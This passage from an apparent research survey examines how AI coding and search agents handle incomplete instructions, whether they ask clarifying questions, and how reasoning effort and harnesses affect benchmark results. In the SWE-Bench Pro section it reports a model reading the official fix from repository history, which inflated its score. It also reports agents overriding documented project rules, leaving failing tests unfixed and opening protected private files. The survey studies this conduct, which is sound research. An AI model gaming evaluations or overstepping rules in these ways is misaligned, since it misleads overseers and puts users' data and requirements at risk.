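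With GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, RepoMAS raised the score from 38.3 to 44.7. Five of the seven other multi-agent systems scored between 9 and 16, far below the model alone, so running more agents was not enough. Recording issues without their supporting evidence lowered RepoMAS's score to 27.5. In coding, tool and verifier feedback first revealed 62% of the latent requirements that RepoMAS discovered, and a final check revealed another 24%.

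Newer models narrow or change the picture:

| Model | Alone | With RepoMAS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.3 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.5 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1 | 94.5 |

GPT-5.5 met nearly all the requirements without the harness, but it was also the judge, and the coding tasks required a plan rather than working code. The results for latent requirements favour the second view. RepoMAS used more tokens than its rivals and devoted them to checking evidence, which helped every model. But the same harness also raised GPT-4o-mini from 87.0% to 99.2% on HumanEval, where the requests are much more complete, so its benefits are not limited to tasks with missing information.

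### Requirements the user does not know

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a benchmark in which the user lacks or misunderstands part of the requirements but the project reveals them. In the paper's example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice, but the owner doesn't know this.

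Such requests appear to be common. In 100 real coding sessions, Liu and colleagues judged 56% of the opening instructions incomplete. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. It could not have inferred all of these at the start, because some inferences relied on errors that appeared during the session.

TiGanEval has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. Asking the simulated user helps little, because the user answers from the same partial understanding and tells the agent to consult the project when it doesn't know. If a delivery fails, the user describes a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, up to a total of four deliveries.

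Liu and colleagues compared a prompt that told agents to carry out the instruction literally with one that told them to treat it as evidence and investigate the project. The table gives the share of tasks on which the agent met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first delivery | Investigating, first delivery | Investigating, within four deliveries | Full information, one delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
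| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |

Across the eight strongest models, the partial instruction lowered first-delivery success by 53 to 67 points. Counting a delivery as successful only if it met all five requirements makes the loss look steeper, as missed blockers did in HiL-Bench. The share of individual requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points.

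The data-processing inequality cannot explain this loss, because the project contains everything the agent needs. In an audit of 100 failed runs, 72 failed because the agent mishandled evidence. In 25 of those 72, the agent replaced a documented project rule with one of its own. In another 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it. More exploration would not have helped in those 21 runs, since the agent had already seen the evidence.

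The evidence partly supports the second view. Agents given the investigating prompt met a share of requirements on the first delivery that was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than with the literal prompt. This comparison overstates the benefit of investigating, because the literal prompt forbade agents to infer anything and ordinary prompts do not. Adding a separate planning phase left GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate at 3.1% and lowered Kimi-K3's from 21.9% to 17.2%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

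Liu and colleagues conclude that the model itself has to improve. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests a possible cause: developers usually optimise agents to finish with few interactions, so agents have little incentive to explore. This explanation resembles the third view but implies a different remedy. Training an agent to read the logs might prevent the double charge, but training it to question the shop owner would not. Neither paper provides evidence on this, and Liu and colleagues did not train any models.

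### When a wider search misses what the user wanted

A deep research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Such an agent has a vast amount of material to explore, but the material may not show which question the user meant to ask. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, the researchers examined 176 queries that three junior researchers had to rewrite after a disappointing answer. The first versions left out the scope in 45% of cases, precise terminology in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%. The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark queries and scored the answers against the original question. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, the average scores were:

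| Agent | Complete query | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms made generic | All applicable details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 79% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61% | 50% | 47% | 45% | 22% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84% | 76% | 68% | 62% | 33% |

The columns cover different subsets of queries, and only 27 queries contained preferences to remove. The effects also varied across benchmarks. On ScholarQA-Bench, removing the scope significantly lowered scores for only one of the three agents.

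One query was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83% to 42%. That may still have been a good answer to the shortened query. LHAW would try to discard such variants as new tasks, but this study kept them, so some of the losses come from agents answering the query they were given. The citations were no less accurate, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on the wrong subject.

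When all the applicable details were missing, the agents retrieved more new documents and switched topics more often. They did not use what they had read any more in later searches, and more of their search terms came from neither the query nor the documents. The extra searching didn't recover the user's intended scope, which favours the first view for this kind of gap. Replacing a technical term with a generic one was sometimes harmless because the remaining words identified the subject. When a query about improving biogas mentioned only "a mineral adsorbent" and "a base", DR Tulu still wrote about zeolite and sodium hydroxide, and its score rose.

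The agents rarely asked for clarification. GPT-5.4 did so on 18% of the ResearchQA queries with all applicable details removed, but on fewer than 2% when only the scope was missing. The other two agents asked on about 1% or less in both cases. GPT-5.4 could evidently recognise a very vague query, as expected under the third view, but it usually missed the less obvious omission of a scope, even though that also lowered its score. Runs that stopped to ask received no reply, so GPT-5.4's questions may account for some of its loss on the vaguest queries.

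## Whether more inference compute makes an agent notice a gap and ask

Extra compute could raise any of the three terms in the earlier formula for an agent's score on an incomplete task, *U* = *F*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*g*]. The agent might do the rest of the task better (*F*), find or guess the missing detail more often (*g*), or get it from the user more often (*a*). Most experiments on compute use complete tasks, so they measure only *F*, and even the gains in *F* are uneven.

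### More attempts at complete tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by running commands in a terminal. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini five attempts at each task. They compared parallel sampling with sequential refinement, in which the model read a summary of its last attempt before making the next one. The table gives each model's average pass@1.

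| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five parallel attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive attempts | 69.3% | 76.9% |

Without unit tests, the model either chose the best of its parallel attempts or submitted its last revision. Parallel sampling raised scores by 4.1 points and refinement raised them by 1.1 points (about one task), though refinement lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 73.0%. With tests, parallel sampling gained 14.4 points and refinement gained 9.3. Refinement reached 87.1% when a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

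The same tests picked the winning attempt and scored it, so the larger gains depend on an oracle that the pit-stop agent would not have.

### Higher reasoning effort at complete tasks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract's phrase "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" is too strong because the 21 include ties. The models date from 2025, and the high setting for Claude allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not hold for newer models that reason for much longer.

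*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models. Higher effort often raised the total number of tasks solved, but every model failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest setting that it solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra-high effort, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

Chance can produce losses like these. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time at both settings, and each setting gets one run, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that it succeeds at the lower setting and fails at the higher one, and the same chance of the opposite. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per setting. When they made four runs on another software benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. So the losses don't show that more reasoning makes particular tasks harder,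 but a user who pays for higher effort still can't count on a better result in a single run.

Higher effort also led GPT-5.6-sol to look up answers more often. SWE-Bench Pro's repositories contain their own history, which can include the official fix. The model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of effort had come from looking up the fix.

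*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) describes a similar shift. With more effort, agents can use less of their reasoning to draw conclusions from what they already have, and more to retrieve, interpret and verify. This could raise *g* on an incomplete task, but the paper provides no evidence about *a* because its eight categories of action don't include asking a user.

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after an external check fails. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with using the highest effort every time. The method would do little for the pit-stop agent, which would retry at the highest effort only if the check included the threshold.

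### From a gap to an answer

Before an agent can get a missing detail from the user, it normally has to notice the gap, decide to ask, and word a question that brings out the detail. If *n* is the chance that it notices, *d* the chance that it asks once it has noticed, and *w* the chance that its question gets the detail, then

$$a=n\,d\,w$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent notices 80% of gaps, asks about a quarter of those, and words 90% of its questions well. It then gets the missing detail for 18% of gaps. Perfect wording would raise that to only 20%, while asking about twice as many of the gaps it notices would raise it to 36%. Extra compute therefore helps most if it improves the weakest step.

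### Reasoning for longer instead of asking

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from 582 school mathematics problems. They measured how often models abstained, by asking for the missing number or explaining that the problem had no definite answer. Nobody replied to the models' questions.

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained when number missing |
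|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek distillation of Qwen2.5-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The first two models in the table answer without long reasoning, and the other four are reasoning models. When a problem was missing a number, the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as on complete problems, but most abstained less often than GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2 when it was asked for the value of *a* and given no other information.

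Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often suspected early on that something was missing but did not commit to that judgement. Instead, they reread the question, guessed what the user had meant and doubted their guesses.

These results compare different models, so they can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of training. The two Qwen models are relatively similar, and the reasoning one wrote ten times as much and abstained about half as often, but it was also trained on DeepSeek's outputs. A reasoning model can also do better than an ordinary one. On harder competition problems with a premise missing, o1 abstained 30.8% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4o.

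Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, tested more directly whether reasoning models ask for missing information. They made 1,311 incomplete problems by removing either a premise or the goal from complete ones. For example, a problem might ask for a bicycle's speed in inches per second without giving its speed in any unit, or give its speed without asking anything. Five reasoning models received the problems either alone or with an instruction to ask for any information they needed. The table averages the models' results over the study's two problem sets.

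| Problem | Asked, problem alone | Asked, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Premise missing | 26% | 50% |
| Goal missing | 16% | 49% |
| Complete | 2% | 4% |

The instruction roughly doubled how often the models asked about missing premises and tripled how often they asked about missing goals, while adding few questions about complete problems. All five models were already reasoning at length without the instruction, so reasoning alone had not produced these extra questions.

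Huang and colleagues also had a judge model read the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Plus when they did not ask. In about 20% of these failures where a premise was missing, the model recognised in its reasoning that it needed to ask. In one example, the model concluded that it should request more details, drafted a question, and then gave a final answer anyway.

These figures allow a rough estimate of *n* and *d* for DeepSeek R1. Given only the problem, it asked about 20% of the missing premises. If it recognised the need to ask every time it asked, and in a little under a quarter of the cases where it didn't, then it recognised the need in almost 40% of problems and acted on it about half the time. With the instruction, it recognised the need in almost 60% and acted on it about 80% of the time. The instruction seems to have improved both steps.

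Noticing can be defined more loosely to include any reasoning that addresses the gap, such as assuming a value. Failing to ask then looks like a larger problem than failing to notice, because the model's reasoning addressed the gap in about three quarters of the failures. By this definition, DeepSeek R1 noticed about 80% of the missing premises but asked about only a quarter of those. More reasoning can make a model less likely to ask if the model uses it to find an assumption that makes the problem solvable.

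When the goal was missing, by contrast, the models almost always made one up and solved for it. The judge found that they had recognised the need to ask in only 1–5% of the failures. They also tended to choose goals that took little work, so their reasoning was often no longer than on complete problems.

### What asking costs in reasoning

On problems with a missing premise from MATH 500, one of the two collections, DeepSeek R1 
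with the instruction reasoned 0.61 times as long as on complete problems when it asked about the premise, and 2.11 times as long when it didn't. Without the instruction, its reasoning was more than twice as long as on complete problems whether it asked or not. The shorter reasoning seems to depend on the model being told from the start that it can respond with a question.

Huang and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepSeek R1's responses to complete and incomplete problems. One version learned only from the final responses, and the other learned from the reasoning as well. These are the results on problems from MATH 500:

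| Version | Asked, premise missing | Asked, goal missing | Solved, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on responses only | 78% | 95% | 73% |
| Trained on reasoning and responses | 57% | 63% | 81% |

The version that reasoned at length solved more of the complete problems and asked about fewer of the incomplete ones. This is what we would expect under the first view if the extra compute went into solving instead of asking. However, the two versions differ in what they learned as well as in how long they reason. The version trained only on responses also asked more needless questions, on 13% of the complete problems from the harder collection compared with 8% for the other version.

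### Several responses to one incomplete problem

Huang and colleagues sampled several responses to each problem and found that this made no significant difference to their results. This is expected if they averaged the samples, because each sample has the same chance of containing a question. Whether sampling helps an agent ask depends on how the harness combines the responses.

Suppose a model asks about an incomplete problem 25% of the time and its responses are independent. At least one of five responses will contain a question 76% of the time, but a majority will contain one only 10% of the time. Compared with sampling one response, sampling five would therefore make the agent ask about three times as often if the harness passes on any question, but less often if the harness follows the majority.

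Passing on every question from the sampled responses to the user also increases false alarms. If each response to a complete problem has a 2% chance of containing a needless question, five responses will include at least one such question about 10% of the time. And if the model always asks about the same quarter of problems and never about the rest, extra samples won't reveal new gaps. Active task disambiguation avoids this second problem because it looks for disagreement between solutions, even when none of them contains a question.

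### A search agent that asked more at higher effort

The main evidence that more reasoning can help an agent ask comes from *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026). Its benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, most of them originally in Chinese, that an agent answers by searching the web in several steps. In each question, one to three steps contain an ambiguity or a false description, which a simulated user can clear up.

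One question refers to a game by Pathea Games that "won an award". Two of the studio's games fit, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks, the user recalls that the game won bronze in a particular independent games competition, and another search then leads to *Sandrock*. If the agent guesses *Portia*, it can still find a publisher and continue with no sign that it is researching the wrong game.

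Tao and colleagues ran ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro at medium and high effort, without telling it that questions might be ambiguous. Its average score rose from 45.7% at medium effort to 54.0% at high effort. Ambiguity recall, the share of ambiguities it caught, rose from 37.2% to 47.3%. Detection F1, which also penalises needless questions, rose by 9.0 points to 61.9%.

At high effort, the agent answered 43.1% of the questions correctly and completed 63.6% of the steps. The mean of those two figures, ambiguity recall and detection F1 is 54.0%, so the average score appears to combine all four rather than measure only correct answers. If so, correct answers and completed steps rose by an average of about seven points, less than either ambiguity recall or detection F1.

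This is a counterexample to the claim that extra reasoning only makes an agent more thorough about the wrong task. A search agent can collect several candidates and then notice that the request doesn't distinguish between them, whereas the model in the mathematics problems had nothing to look up. At high effort, Doubao also wrote 69% more tokens and read 31% more, so the improvement may come partly from additional searches.

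### How far one model's result generalises

The comparison covers one model, one increase in effort and one kind of task. Tao and colleagues note that the search engine can return different results on different days, which adds noise to any comparison between runs. The result shows that more effort can make a model ask more, but it gives little basis for predicting how large the effect would be in another model or in a codebase.

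The benchmark's other results suggest that effort has a limited effect. Tao and colleagues ran every model with adjustable effort at its highest setting, and nine of the eleven models still had a detection F1 below 50%. Models differed from each other by much more than Doubao's nine-point gain. Qwen3.6-Max scored 16.0% with its reasoning mode on.

A reminder to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary had a larger effect than the increase in effort. Adding it to the prompt raised Doubao's detection F1 by a further 12.0 points and its share of correct answers from 43.1% to 50.2%. Across the ten models with usable results, the reminder raised detection F1 from 45.3% to 64.9%, but correct answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7's correct answers fell from 39.8% to 38.9%, even though it asked almost twice as many questions.

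The experiment also can't show the difference in gains between unambiguous and ambiguous questions, because Tao and colleagues did not run Doubao at medium effort on the unambiguous ones. At high effort, it answered 71.4% of those correctly. If correct answers to the ambiguous questions did rise by about seven points, the gain on the unambiguous questions would be larger only if medium effort scored below about 64% on them.

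More searching did not by itself resolve the ambiguities. Tao and colleagues compared how nine models handled the same 146 ambiguous steps:

| What the agent did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched at most three times, then guessed | 56.5% |
| Searched more than three times, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

The table doesn't show that extra searches reduce accuracy, because the steps that led to more searching may also have been harder. The 93.4% also doesn't show that a question would have worked equally well on the steps where agents guessed. But an agent that searches repeatedly has often found several candidates, and Tao and colleagues interpret the low success rate as a failure to ask about that uncertainty. In the formula, *n* is fairly high in these cases and *d* is zero.

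False descriptions were often easier for agents to detect than ambiguous ones, probably because a search turns up evidence that the description is false. When two games or two rankings both fit the request, the agent can pick one without meeting a contradiction. Extra fact-checking should therefore help more with false descriptions than with a vague word such as "quick".

### Knowing how much is missing

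Models are much better at noticing gaps when a prompt raises the possibility that information is missing. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues asked models how many additional facts they needed to solve logic puzzles. The models answered "none" for only 0.6% of the incomplete puzzles. They were worse at estimating how many facts were missing. When two were missing, the models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

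The models also had trouble identifying which facts were missing. When two were missing, no model chose exactly the right pair in more than 40% of puzzles, and telling the models how many to choose helped only modestly. So an agent can correctly notice that something is missing and still stop after one question when it needs to ask two.

The study then let models ask a program for one fact at a time. The prompt said the initial facts were insufficient, so this part tests which questions models choose and when they stop, not whether they decide to ask unprompted. On the logic puzzles and gene-regulation problems, allowing more turns generally increased the share of runs in which the model obtained enough information. Spreading the same number of questions over more turns also often helped, because the model could use each answer to choose its next question. On arithmetic problems, however,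 a limit of one question per turn often led models to stop early and guess.

Extra turns are a form of extra compute, but each one also brings in a new fact. The experiment doesn't compare reasoning-effort settings, although the models' written reasoning suggests what longer reasoning would need to contain. A general remark that more information was needed had almost no association with later success on the logic puzzles. Models were more likely to obtain enough information if their early reasoning named the specific missing facts, even after the researchers controlled for its length.

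### The wording of questions

When models in DiscoBench asked questions without a reminder in the prompt, between 79% and 95% of those questions targeted the actual ambiguity, depending on the model. Qwen3.6-Max was at the top of that range but asked only 0.07 questions per task, or about 15 in total. An agent that asks so rarely may be choosing only the most obvious gaps, so its accuracy could fall if it asked more. Doubao's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 87.5% when the reminder made it ask more often.

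Huang and colleagues' *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* also found that the questions models asked were fairly accurate. Extra compute has little room to improve *w* on tasks like these, because an agent that has found two games or noticed a missing speed already knows what to ask. Wording the question is harder when the agent can't easily name the gap. In HiL-Bench, only 26% to 57% of the models' questions targeted a blocker, and Kobalczyk and colleagues showed that comparing candidate questions could help weaker models.

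Neither DiscoBench nor the mathematics experiments report how effort affects the wording. Higher effort may not help if it only produces more questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as agents asked more questions, because irrelevant or unusable answers took up space in the agent's context and offset the benefit of useful ones.

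## Whether a better harness changes the result

A better harness could help the pit-stop agent write its query, find a definition of "quick" in the database, or ask the user for the threshold. Most harness comparisons use fully specified tasks, so they measure only how well agents do work the request already describes.

### When the requirements are stated

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a coding agent can keep up with a stream of changes. The agent builds a small web server from a written specification, then receives up to 100 change requests, such as renaming a field or adding a new kind of record. The run ends when the server fails its tests and the agent can't repair it within two retries. The instructions contain everything the agent needs to pass.

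Sobal and colleagues paired seven open models with six harnesses. The stronger models lasted up to six times as long in their best harness as in their worst, while the weaker ones did badly in every harness. GLM-5 averaged 57.0 turns in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, but only 15.1 in Mini-SWE, where the model can only type shell commands. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 33.1 turns in Mini-SWE, ahead of GLM-5, although that lead could be due to chance.

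Some of these losses had little to do with writing code. OpenHands raises an error when an agent sends the same message four times in a row, which then made every later request in the session fail. With ten retries allowed, this error ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs in OpenHands. Even with a good harness, results depended on outside information. When test feedback showed only that something had failed, GLM-5's average in OpenCode dropped from 57.0 turns to 10.7.

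Harnesses seem to matter much less on single software issues. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared changing the harness with rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered 13% of outcomes, as did a rerun, while changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

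Liu and Han did find real effects for particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of tasks, probably in part because it doesn't continue a response that hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. For one model, the choice of harness also changed the cost per task by up to a factor of four, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

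Larger effects appear when a harness removes a specific obstacle. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a small context window of 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and reacted to stalled work raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three harness designs running the same model on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and found gaps of up to 28 points. The largest gap was with Claude Opus 4.7, so a more capable model isn't necessarily less sensitive to its harness. But one of the designs used different web tools, which may account for some of the gap.

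The size of the effect also varies between models from the same developer. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 13.0% in Qwen Code. GPT-6 Sol passed 39.0% in Codex and 32.5% in Qwen Code, though the Codex run used a higher effort setting.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses with each of four models and found that the ranking of harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark. Some failures do seem to come from the harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that OpenCode tended to stall in idle loops and OpenHands to run out of turns, with both models tested. But if no harness is best even on fully specified tasks, a harness's leaderboard position is a poor guide to how it will handle underspecified ones.

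### Seven versions of the same task

AM-Bench is the most thorough test of harnesses on incomplete tasks. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including setting file permissions, transcribing audio and summarising access logs. Each task has a full version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), making 20,160 runs in total.

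A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the original task and obeys all its original restrictions, including any that the incomplete version leaves out. These are the averages over all 20 pairings of model and harness:

| Version | Completed | Obeyed restrictions | Succeeded | Tokens per run | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 | – |
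| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 | 4.9% |

Success fell from 76.5% to 12.5% when the goal was missing. In one example, the full request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version without a goal includes the file name and some restrictions, but no task. Agents asked about missing goals more often than about any other missing information, but in fewer than a third of runs.

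When a constraint was missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full information, but their success rate was 0% because every completed run broke a rule that the request no longer mentioned. This figure exaggerates how badly agents handle missing constraints, since at least one of the requests encouraged the violation. In a scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private data. The incomplete version removes the ban and the warnings and tells the agent to use any validation material that looks useful, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

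*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests permissions by varying how clear an instruction is while keeping the environment and the safe action the same. It covers 69 task families in running and maintaining software systems, and five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction left the target ambiguous. Signs that an action could do widespread damage only weakly affected their behaviour.

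In AM-Bench, all six kinds of gap also made agents use more tokens. With an ambiguous context, they used 69% more than with full information, and their success rate was 49 points lower. Huang and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 in Codex called tools for irrelevant sources in 75% of its ambiguous-context runs, compared with 1% of its full-information runs. This fits the first view, since the agent used its extra computation on sources that the request gave it no good way to choose between. But Huang and colleagues didn't control how many tokens the agents used, so the figures can't show what a larger or smaller budget would have done.

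### Rankings that change when information is missing

The harness that scored best on complete tasks also scored best on incomplete ones, but the order of the others changed. In the table below, the first two columns show success rates averaged across all five models. The last column shows the estimated success rate if every question had received a complete answer.

| Harness | Full information | Six incomplete versions | Runs with a question | Estimate with answers |
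|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.0% | 22.2% | 10.7% | 29.6% |
| NanoBot | 79.9% | 16.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% |
| NullClaw | 76.1% | 19.9% | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| OpenClaw | 69.2% | 20.7% | 8.5% | 25.8% |

Switching from OpenClaw to Codex adds 11.8 points on complete tasks but only 1.5 on incomplete ones. Switching from NanoBot to Codex adds more on incomplete tasks (6.0 points) than on complete ones (1.1 points). Every harness scored zero on the versions with missing constraints, which slightly narrows the gaps between harnesses on incomplete tasks but doesn't explain either result.

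The averages also hide large differences between models. This table shows what happened to each model's success rate when it moved from OpenClaw to NullClaw:

| Model | Change on complete tasks | Change on incomplete tasks | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +41.0 points | +8.6 points | 32.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | −8.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +2.8 | −4.0 | 6.8 |
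| GLM-5.3 | +5.5 | −0.6 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −14.6 | 0.0 | −14.6 |

On incomplete tasks, the same change of harness helped DeepSeek V4 Pro and hurt GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well in both harnesses on complete tasks, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown this drop. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost almost 15 points on complete tasks and nothing on incomplete ones. The smaller differences may be due to chance, given how much Liu and Han's results varied between reruns.

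The ranking of models changed even more. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full information but came fourth and fifth on the incomplete versions, where DeepSeek V4 Flash led. The order of the five models stays the same in the estimates that supply answers to their questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna asked the fewest questions, so the GPT models' low ranks don't seem to come from stopping to ask questions that nobody answered.

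Rankings also depend on whether a user needs one success or reliable success. Codex succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1% of the incomplete versions, compared with 28.1% for NullClaw. But NullClaw succeeded all three times on 12.1%, compared with 9.7% for Codex.

### Questions that received no reply

Agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks, about two and a half times as often as in any other harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). How often an agent asks therefore depends on its harness as well as its model, whereas a simple version of the third view would imply that it depends on the model alone.

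Agents in NullClaw asked questions more often than agents in the other three harnesses, by 17 percentage points on incomplete tasks and by 6 points on complete ones, where questions were needless. Among the other three, the average rate of asking varied less between harnesses than between models.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to wait for an answer failed the task. The estimates assign an agent's average score on the full task to each run in which it asked a question. This raises success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing and puts NullClaw ahead of Codex. When a constraint is missing, success rises only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents asked questions in just 4.9% of those runs.

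The estimates probably overstate how well an agent does when it asks late. If the agent reads a protected file and then asks for permission, the calculation gives it the same score as an agent that knew the rule from the start. The calculation also leaves out the tokens spent before the question and the time a person would take to answer.

Each run had a limit of 300 seconds, which could have cut short some useful exploration. The limit ended 9.5% of runs with an ambiguous context and 3.9% of runs with full information. When Huang and colleagues left those runs out, the success rates were 30.8% and 79.2%, so the time limit explains little of the gap between the two conditions.

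### Current coding tools with default settings

In HiL-Dynamics, agents did get replies from a simulated human. Trinh and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and OpenCode with GLM-5.1 on tasks from HiL-Bench. Each task has several gaps that only the simulated human can fill. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity have their own tools for questioning the user, and the researchers gave OpenCode a version of `ask_human`.

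With default settings, all four agents rarely asked for clarification. Codex reached a pass@3 of 7% and Claude Code 3%, on a benchmark where agents with full information reach 80–90%. Trinh and colleagues conclude that better harnesses have not enabled agents to judge when to ask.

The low scores partly reflect how the products were designed. Some of these harnesses are meant to have the agent ask questions during planning, and they strongly discourage or block questions once it has started to write code. According to Anthropic's documentation, clarifying questions are especially common in Claude Code's plan mode, where the agent explores the code and proposes a plan before changing anything. GitHub (2026) introduced the question tool in its Copilot command-line agent as part of a similar mode.

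Agents often can't notice a gap in the task while planning. In *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that Codex can open a question dialog only in Plan Mode. In the post's example, a test expects an order total of $42, but the code produces $46.20. Only the user knows whether the code or the test is wrong, and the conflict doesn't appear until the agent runs the test. Most HiL-Bench gaps also emerge during the work, so if a harness allows questions only during planning, even a model that would otherwise ask couldn't ask about many of them.

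The harness also affected when agents asked questions. GPT models tended to ask early in SWE-agent, but GPT-5.5 explored the code first in Codex. GPT-5.5 also failed differently in the two harnesses. It checked its work far less in SWE-agent, while in Codex it often submitted code despite visible errors.

### Two changes to the instructions

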